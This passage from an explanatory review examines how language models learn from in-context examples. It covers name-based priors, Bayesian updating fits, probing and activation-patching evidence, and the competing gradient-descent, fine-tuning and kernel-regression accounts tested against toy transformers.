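The predicted values were also often close to those implied by the names. Gemini 3 Flash was typically off by 0.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 by 56%. In ten of the tasks, the formula contains an undisclosed constant that changes from one set of examples to the next. To predict accurately on these tasks, a model has to infer the constant from the examples and use its pretrained knowledge to determine the roles of the inputs.

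### Examples that contradict the names

The researchers next replaced some of the five examples with ones that contradicted the names. In the kinetic-energy illustration, such an example would give the energy for mass 2 and speed 4 as 8, when the true value is 16. They did this for 12 of the tasks, with and without names. The table gives the median relation scores across the five models.

| Contradicting examples | With names | Neutral descriptions |
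|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.37 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0.00 | −0.68 |
| 5 | −0.24 | −0.86 |

Names made the models slower to follow the contradicting examples. The study expresses this effect as a prior weight, which is the increase in score from adding names divided by the gap between the score without names and a perfect score of 1. With five contradicting examples, the score was −0.86 without names and −0.24 with them, so the prior weight is (−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86), or about a third.

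The prior weight, averaged over one to five contradicting examples, was 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-5.2, 0.29 for Qwen3.5-397B and 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The weight also depended on the task, and was 1.00 for soil shear strength because the predictions followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them.

The scores without names are the most relevant for comparing the models with toy learners. Least squares on the logarithms needs only one example with unequal inputs to find both exponents of a noiseless power law such as kinetic energy, so its score would drop to −1 immediately. On the two power-law tasks in this experiment, the models' median scores after one such example were −0.08 and −0.20. The models moved towards the examples, but far more slowly than this algorithm would.

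### The Bayesian observer

A Bayesian learner also moves gradually from its prior towards the data, so the researchers compared the models with a simple Bayesian observer. It considers only two hypotheses: the relationship that the names imply, and the same relationship with the inputs exchanged. After k contradicting examples, its probability for the relationship in the names is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − k·b)))

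Here a is the logarithm of the prior odds in favour of the names, and b measures how strongly one contradicting example counts against them. The predicted relation score is 2P − 1. Without names, a is zero and b is unchanged, so in this account names change only the prior.

For Claude Opus 4.5, the typical fitted values were a prior probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and a factor of 1.35 per contradicting example. Five contradicting examples divide the odds by 1.35⁵, or about 4.5, which leaves odds of 2 to 1 and a score of 0.33. After 20 contradicting examples, the probability is about 2% and the score is −0.96.

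The researchers tested this observer on prompts with 20 examples. They fitted a and b for each task using prompts with up to five contradicting examples, then predicted the scores for prompts with 8 to 20 contradicting examples. For every model except DeepSeek-V3.2, the average score with names was within 0.10 of the prediction. Predictions for individual tasks were much less accurate, with typical errors of 0.26 to 0.58 on a scale from −1 to 1.

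DeepSeek-V3.2 departed from the observer's predictions. With names, its scores were 0.40 lower on average than predicted, so it followed the contradicting examples too quickly. Each of these examples also counted about 2.2 times as much with names as without them, which conflicts with the assumption that names change only the prior. A separate test of overall fit did not reject the observer for any model, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had the worst fit.

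The study describes the other four models as consistent with Bayesian updating. This fairly describes the overall curve, but the data don't determine the strength of the updating. If only two noiseless formulas were possible, one contradicting example would rule out the first completely, but the fitted factors ranged from 1.07 to 1.58. A learner that allows for errors in the data or for many other formulas would have reason to update more cautiously. The observer models neither of these and adjusts b to match each model's behaviour. *Variable names provide priors* also acknowledges that its behavioural evidence doesn't establish that the models update this way internally.

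### When examples displace a known formula

Examples can also make a model use its knowledge less even when the examples agree with that knowledge. In *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to solve problems based on 60 scientific formulas and write out its reasoning. Each prompt included either no examples or ten from the same formula as the problem. A second model classified each solution by whether it derived the answer from a known formula, fitted a pattern to data, or mixed the two.

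With examples, the share of solutions that relied on the formula alone fell in all five fields, by 6 to 20 percentage points. In economics, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.7%. In one problem, GPT-5.2 derived the correct answer, 1481.5, from a standard model of competition when it had no examples. When it had examples, it interpolated between two of them and answered 1544.8. In geoscience, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 68.7%. Without examples, the model had often recalled the right formula but used the wrong convention for its parameters, and the examples gave it the information to correct this.

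*Variable names provide priors* suggests that this suppression is also consistent with Bayesian updating, because a prior matters less as data accumulate. This explanation doesn't fit the economics results well. Examples generated by a formula are evidence for that formula, so a Bayesian learner that already favoured it should become more confident in it and make better predictions. More likely, a list of inputs and outputs prompts the model to choose a different written method.

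### What anonymised prompts leave open

Anonymised prompts allow the fairest comparison with toy learners of these conditions, because they remove most of the knowledge that a toy learner lacks. The rise in R² from 0.003 with five examples to 0.825 with 100 is good evidence that language models learn from the values in the prompt. But some clues remain, because nine of the 20 datasets contain text values, such as "male" and "female", that stayed in the main experiment's anonymised prompts.

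The models' written reasoning suggests that they picked up some of these clues. The researchers trained a classifier to identify a dataset's field from a reasoning trace, after removing every word that also appeared in the prompt. Without variable names, the classifier typically gave the correct field a probability of 0.39 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.42 for Qwen3.5-397B, compared with 0.11 by chance. These traces come from runs with extended reasoning, so they don't show what the models did when answering directly.

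With 100 examples, TabPFN's median R² was 0.908, so the language models prompted without names probably missed some predictable variation. But the true functions and noise levels are unknown, so nobody knows how much of TabPFN's remaining error is noise. Researchers also can't use any input they like to distinguish two algorithms, because they only know the outputs for inputs that someone measured.

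A model that predicts well on real data may still be unable to learn a random linear function with as many variables. Real variables often overlap in what they measure, so a model can predict well without finding each variable's separate effect. In the linear tasks of Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, the ten inputs had independent weights, and GPT-4o-mini's errors on Gaussian inputs did not fall as the number of examples increased from 10 to 500. Testing whether newer models do better would require randomly generated functions with purely numeric inputs and neutral labels.

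## Measurements inside pretrained models

To show that language models and toy learners share a mechanism, researchers need evidence from the internals of both. Several well-known studies of the internals of pretrained models used language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Those results are only indirect evidence about numeric tasks, because a language model learns what a positive review is during pretraining but can't learn the weights of a random linear function in advance.

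### What would count as evidence

If a language model does regression the way a toy learner does, a probe should be able to recover the fitted weights from the model's activations. When examples are few or noisy, the fitted weights differ from the function's true weights, so the experimenter can check which set the activations match.

The next step is to change those activations and see whether the prediction changes as the algorithm implies. For the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3, Xᵀy is (5, 3). Suppose an experimenter found where a network stores Xᵀy and raised the second number from 3 to 4, leaving everything else alone. The prediction at (0, 1) would then change by a different amount under each algorithm:

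| Algorithm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1 | 3 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| One gradient step, η = 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Unlike a probe for Xᵀy, this intervention could tell the three algorithms apart.

Finally, both networks should use the same kinds of components to make their predictions. The networks differ in size, so an experimenter can't compare them layer by layer but can compare what their components do and in what order. For example, if early attention heads in both networks copy each output next to its input, disabling those heads should damage both networks' predictions in the same way.

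The usual tool for such interventions is activation patching. The experimenter runs a model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how the answer changes. Suppose the source prompt has weights (2, 1) and query (0, 1), and the receiving prompt has weights (1, 3) and query (1, 2). The correct answer to the receiving prompt is 7. After patching, the answer should become 4 if the copied activation carries the fitted weights, or 1 if it carries only the source prompt's answer.

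Patching shows that an activation contributes to a behaviour in a particular set-up, but it doesn't give a complete account of the model's algorithm, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) notes. *Weight Patching* (2026) adds that the results depend on how the experimenter builds the altered input and which output they measure. An important activation may also just pass on something that an earlier part of the network computed. *Weight Patching* therefore intervenes on the weights to find the parts that produce a capability.

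Researchers have already used patching on related tasks. According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Stolfo and colleagues found that language models doing arithmetic use attention to pass relevant information from early to late layers. Todd and colleagues found "function vectors", activations that make a language model carry out a specific procedure. In regression, a function vector could support either side of the debate, because it might select a procedure the model learned in pretraining or contain numbers fitted to the examples. To find out, an experimenter could take vectors from prompts with gradually changing regression weights and check whether the patched predictions change gradually too.

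### Points on a line

Yousefi, Betthauser and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding In-Context Learning*, looked for fitted quantities in Llama-2 70B and Vicuna 13B during a numeric task. They wrote 256 prompts using 16 different lines. Each prompt listed two to eight points, stated that they fell on the same line, and asked for the y-value at a new x. In one prompt, the points were (0.86, 22.2), (0.44, 13.8) and (0.63, 17.6), and the new x was 0.49. The line is y = 20x + 5, so the answer is 14.8.

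Both models' errors fell as the number of points increased. Two points determine a line, so a least-squares fit with a constant term would have been exact in every prompt. The models evidently did not compute this fit accurately when they had only two points.

Yousefi and colleagues combined the activation vectors for all of a prompt's tokens into one vector by keeping the largest value of each entry. They then measured how well these vectors reflected the slope of the line in two ways. First, they used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. They calculated how similar the vectors were for every pair of prompts and correlated these similarities with a table that had a 1 for pairs of lines with the same slope and a 0 for all other pairs. Second, they trained a probe to identify which of eight slopes a prompt's line had.

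Both measures improved with more points in all five layers examined except the first. The models' errors were also smaller when the probe was more accurate. Averaging the token vectors instead of taking the largest values gave a similar pattern.

These results are what we would expect if the models work out the slope and use it to predict. However, there are other explanations:

- **Size of the outputs.** Steeper lines tend to produce larger outputs, and the largest of eight outputs is a better guide to the slope than the largest of two. A probe could use this even if the model never calculated a slope. The lack of improvement in the first layer suggests that single tokens are not enough, but later layers could represent the size of whole numbers without fitting a line.
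- **Familiar lines.** Yousefi and colleagues describe dividing the prompts into training and test sets, not the lines. If prompts about the same line were in both sets, the probe could have learned to recognise the line.
- **A common cause.** More points made the probe more accurate and the models' errors smaller, so the two would correlate even if the models never used the information that the probe found. A better test would compare prompts with the same number of points.

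Yousefi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate causal circuits. They measured attention only in a separate reading-comprehension task, so their results don't show how information moved between the points. Even if the models use the slope, they could get it from two points, from least squares or from gradient descent. Yousefi and colleagues suggest their findings fit the view that in-context learning is a form of optimisation inside the network, but the findings would also fit many other procedures.

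### The case that prompting works like fine-tuning

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argue that the examples in a prompt affect a language model much as a brief round of fine-tuning would. They start from an algebraic similarity. If gradient descent trains a linear layer with initial weights W₀ on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the trained layer's output for a new input x is:

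(W₀ + ΔW)x = W₀x + Σ eᵢ(xᵢ·x)

Here eᵢ is the error signal for example i, scaled by the step size. An attention layer without softmax also adds up one term per example token. Each term is a vector vᵢ, the token's content, multiplied by the dot product of another vector kᵢ with a vector q from the query:

W₀q + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q)

In this case, W₀q is the output when the prompt contains no examples. The examples therefore have the same effect as temporarily adding a matrix to the layer's weights. Dai and colleagues call the vectors vᵢ "meta-gradients".

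They tested this idea on two ordinary pretrained GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The six datasets were all language tasks: four on sentiment or subjectivity, one on news topics and one on whether one sentence follows from another. They designed the fine-tuning to be as close to prompting as possible. It used the same examples in the same order, with one gradient step per example, and changed only the weights that produce the vectors kᵢ and vᵢ. They then compared the two methods in four ways:

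- **Answers.** Of the queries that the model got wrong without examples and right after fine-tuning, prompting also corrected 86% in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one.
- **Attention outputs.** Prompting and fine-tuning changed the layers' outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23. For random changes, the similarity was about zero.
- **Attention within the query.** The prompted model's attention was more similar to the fine-tuned model's (0.44 and 0.43) than to the original model's (0.34 and 0.36).
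- **Attention to the examples.** The two methods ranked the example tokens in similar orders, with rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.21, compared with about zero for random rankings.

The case is strongest when these results are taken together, because measures of the models' answers and internal behaviour supported the same conclusion, even though nobody had trained the models for in-context learning. Dai and colleagues also used the analogy to design a new form of attention, based on a version of gradient descent that carries over part of its previous updates. In small language models trained from scratch, it raised average accuracy on six in-context learning datasets from 51.9% to 54.7%.

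However, the algebra holds for any attention layer without softmax, even one with random weights. For the layer to be doing gradient descent, the vectors vᵢ must also act as error signals that reduce some loss, which the formula does not guarantee. The improved attention may also have a different explanation, since it gives recent tokens more weight, as Dai and colleagues note, and other researchers had already found that this helps language models.

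The agreement on answers could also have been high if the two methods were unrelated, because the prompted models answered about 76% of all queries correctly, averaged over the datasets. On one sentiment dataset, the smaller model was right 92.7% of the time with prompting and 73.9% with fine-tuning, so the two methods differed on at least 18.8% of the queries. The agreement measure doesn't show this difference because it counts only queries that fine-tuning corrected.

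### Untrained models and random changes

Deutch and colleagues re-examined the internal measures using the 1.3-billion-parameter model and the same language datasets. One problem was that Dai and colleagues had rescaled each attention output to length 1 before calculating how much it had changed, which can make unrelated changes look similar.

Suppose the original output z has length 1, and two random changes r and r′ each have a squared length of 3. Random vectors with many entries are almost at right angles, so z + r and z + r′ each have a length of about 2. Rescaling halves them, and subtracting z leaves measured changes of (r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2. Both contain −z/2, which gives them a cosine similarity of 0.25 even though r and r′ are unrelated. This is higher than both averages that Dai and colleagues reported. Without the rescaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.187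 to 0.102.

Deutch and colleagues also applied the measures to models that cannot do in-context learning. One was an untrained network with the same architecture. Another kept the trained embeddings and normalisation layers, but its other weights were untrained. For attention maps, they compared the changes caused by prompting and fine-tuning rather than the attention weights themselves. The table shows the average similarities across five datasets.

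| Model and method of fine-tuning | Attention outputs | Attention maps |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, ordinary gradient descent | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and normalisation trained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Trained, layer-by-layer gradient descent | 0.17 | 0.32 |

For attention outputs, the untrained network scored as high as the trained one, so the trained model's score is no evidence of learned gradient descent. The evidence from attention maps is mixed, because the trained model scored higher on average but not on every dataset.

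The last row shows results for a modified hypothesis. In ordinary fine-tuning, the change to a layer's weights depends on the layers after it, because the error signal travels backwards from the output. When a model processes a prompt, each layer can use information only from earlier layers. Deutch and colleagues therefore designed a version of gradient descent in which every layer makes its own prediction of the next token and updates its weights separately. This version was more similar to prompting than ordinary fine-tuning was, on both measures.

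They treat this improvement cautiously because the scores are still low and the new method makes much larger updates, which could affect the similarity for unrelated reasons. They also note that their measures assume every layer performs gradient descent, so the measures could miss a model in which only a few layers do.

### Different outputs and different weights

Shen and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning by examining LLaMA-7B's next-token probabilities. They used four language datasets and up to eight examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or one weight matrix in a single middle or late layer, where research on toy learners suggested an internal regression might occur.

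Shen and colleagues mainly measured how many of the ten most likely tokens two methods had in common. Prompting and fine-tuning shared fewer of these tokens than two prompts with the same examples in different orders did. Prompting and fine-tuning also differed in accuracy. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model was right 42% of the time on news topics and 49% on one sentiment dataset. With 512 examples, these figures rose to 69% and 75%, which the researchers describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples.

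This is good evidence that prompting doesn't have the same effect as this kind of fine-tuning, but weaker evidence about gradient descent in general. Shen and colleagues went through the examples 200 times, whereas Dai and colleagues went through them once. Most pairs of models that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned with different learning rates and training times also had few tokens in common, so overlap can be low even when both models are trained by gradient descent.

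They raise three further objections based on the weights of real models:

- **Few zeros.** In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the weight matrices would be zero for a model of LLaMA's size. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries close to zero.
- **A fixed step size.** The constructed weights include the number of examples, which varies from prompt to prompt in practice.
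- **Changing weights.** GPT-J, another language model, kept roughly the same in-context accuracy on news topics over a period of training in which its weights continued to change.

These objections count against the exact construction, but many other sets of weights could do the same computation. For example, rotating all the internal vectors and adjusting the weight matrices to match would remove most of the zeros without changing a linear attention layer's predictions. Softmax attention scores also sum to one, so a layer can average over the examples without storing how many there are.

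Both groups' results seriously weaken the claim that prompting imitates fine-tuning of the whole model. They are only weak evidence against the claim that the model fits a small linear function inside its activations, because Shen and colleagues could not search every part of LLaMA for such a function, and in text classification there may be no linear function of the inputs to find.

### Weighted votes among the examples

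Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, propose a different algorithm. In their version of kernel regression, the prediction is an average of the example outputs, weighted by how similar each example is to the query:

ŷ = Σ yᵢK(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

For classification, this is a weighted vote among the labels. Attention has a similar form, since it also sums contents weighted by scores.

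They support the proposal with a theorem. The theorem assumes that the pretraining text comes from hidden Markov models, simple random processes that move between unseen states and produce a token at each state. Under this assumption, Bayesian prediction approaches kernel regression as the number of examples grows, apart from an error that depends on how much the task differs from the pretraining text.

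Han and colleagues looked for such votes in GPT-J, which has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each. For each head, they took the highest attention weight within each example as its vote. On film-review sentiment, the best head's vote matched GPT-J's answer 89.2% of the time and the correct label 86.4% of the time. On five other language datasets, the best head's vote matched between 63% and 84% of the model's answers.

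Two methods that are usually right will often agree. GPT-J's reported test accuracy on the film reviews was 89.6%, so a method with 86.4% accuracy and unrelated errors would agree with it about 79% of the time. The observed match is higher, but Han and colleagues picked the best of 448 heads, and difficult reviews could cause any two methods to make the same mistakes.

Ridge-regression probes gave the kernel account some further support. In the positions that received most attention, they could recover the labels from the vectors vᵢ and the model's predicted continuations from the vectors kᵢ, as the account would predict. But Han and colleagues did not change any of these vectors to see whether the answers changed, so the probes do not show whether the model used this information. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, they report 97.4% accuracy for the vote of the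 best head and 38.3% for GPT-J itself. If these figures are right, the head's attention contained information that the model mostly failed to use.

If similarity is the dot product of two inputs, the gradient-descent and kernel accounts both use the sum Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x), so the same attention scores can fit either account. Multiplying the sum by a step size gives the prediction after one gradient step from zero weights, and dividing it by the total similarity gives the kernel average. For the examples (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 3 and the query (0, 1), a gradient step with step size 0.2 predicts 0.6 and the kernel average predicts 3. If we double the query to (0, 2), the gradient step predicts 1.2, but the kernel average stays at 3. Changing the scale of the query would therefore help to tell the two accounts apart.

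On numeric tasks, GPT-3 sometimes extended a linear trend beyond the range of the example outputs. Like the nearest-neighbour rule, the kernel account can't explain this if the similarities are all positive, as attention weights are after softmax.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that kernel regression ignores the order of the examples and doesn't explain why language models are sensitive to it. The kernel regression account still fits some of the Boolean results, in which frozen GPT-2 had attention heads that found the nearest example's label.

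### Do toy learners themselves use least squares?

A comparison with toy learners also depends on what the toy learners compute. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) argue that toy learners don't do linear regression at all. The researchers trained more than 30 small transformers on noiseless functions of one variable, f(x) = ax + b. When the test functions came from the same distribution as the training functions, even many of the small models had errors close to zero.

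They then tested the models on functions with larger coefficients. The table compares the squared errors of a 12-layer transformer, trained on functions whose coefficients had a standard deviation of 1, with those from averaging the three nearest neighbours. Least squares would have no error in any row.

| Standard deviation of test coefficients | Transformer | Three nearest neighbours | Always zero |
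|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.03 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 19.22 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 1.09 | 52.23 |
| 10 | 73.5 | 4.01 | 199.31 |

The main cause seems to be a limit on the size of the predictions. Some transformers were trained on functions f(x) = ax + b with a, b and x between −5 and 5, so the largest possible output in training was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. When Naim and colleagues gave their largest model examples of f(x) = 9x, its predictions followed the line up to about 30 and then stayed there. For outputs much further outside the training range, the predictions became erratic. Training on a wider range of values raised the limit but made the models less accurate on small values.

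These results show that the transformers don't carry out least squares for every possible input, but they may still approximate it over a limited range. The slope of 9 was well outside the training range, yet the model predicted the function fairly well as long as the outputs stayed between −30 and 30. A model that could only recall lines from its training would have struggled with this function.

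The limit could also arise after the network has fitted the line. Transformers built like GPT-2 rescale the final vector to a standard size before converting it into an answer, which limits how large the answer can be. If the models of Naim and colleagues share this design, they might estimate a and b correctly but be unable to output 90. Probing for a and b on functions with large outputs would test this, because the estimates should remain accurate even where the predictions level off.

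Naim and colleagues propose instead that the transformers store parts of their training sequences and predict by adjusting the closest ones, though they say they haven't fully shown this. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a related kind of learner on the toy linear task. This learner uses kernel regression to compare whole prompts with those in its training data, whereas the kernel of Han and colleagues compares a query with the examples in the same prompt.

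Language models don't have the same limit on their answers, because they can produce a larger number by writing more digits. Even if a toy learner and a language model fitted a line in the same way, their predictions could differ widely for outputs far outside the toy learner's training range.
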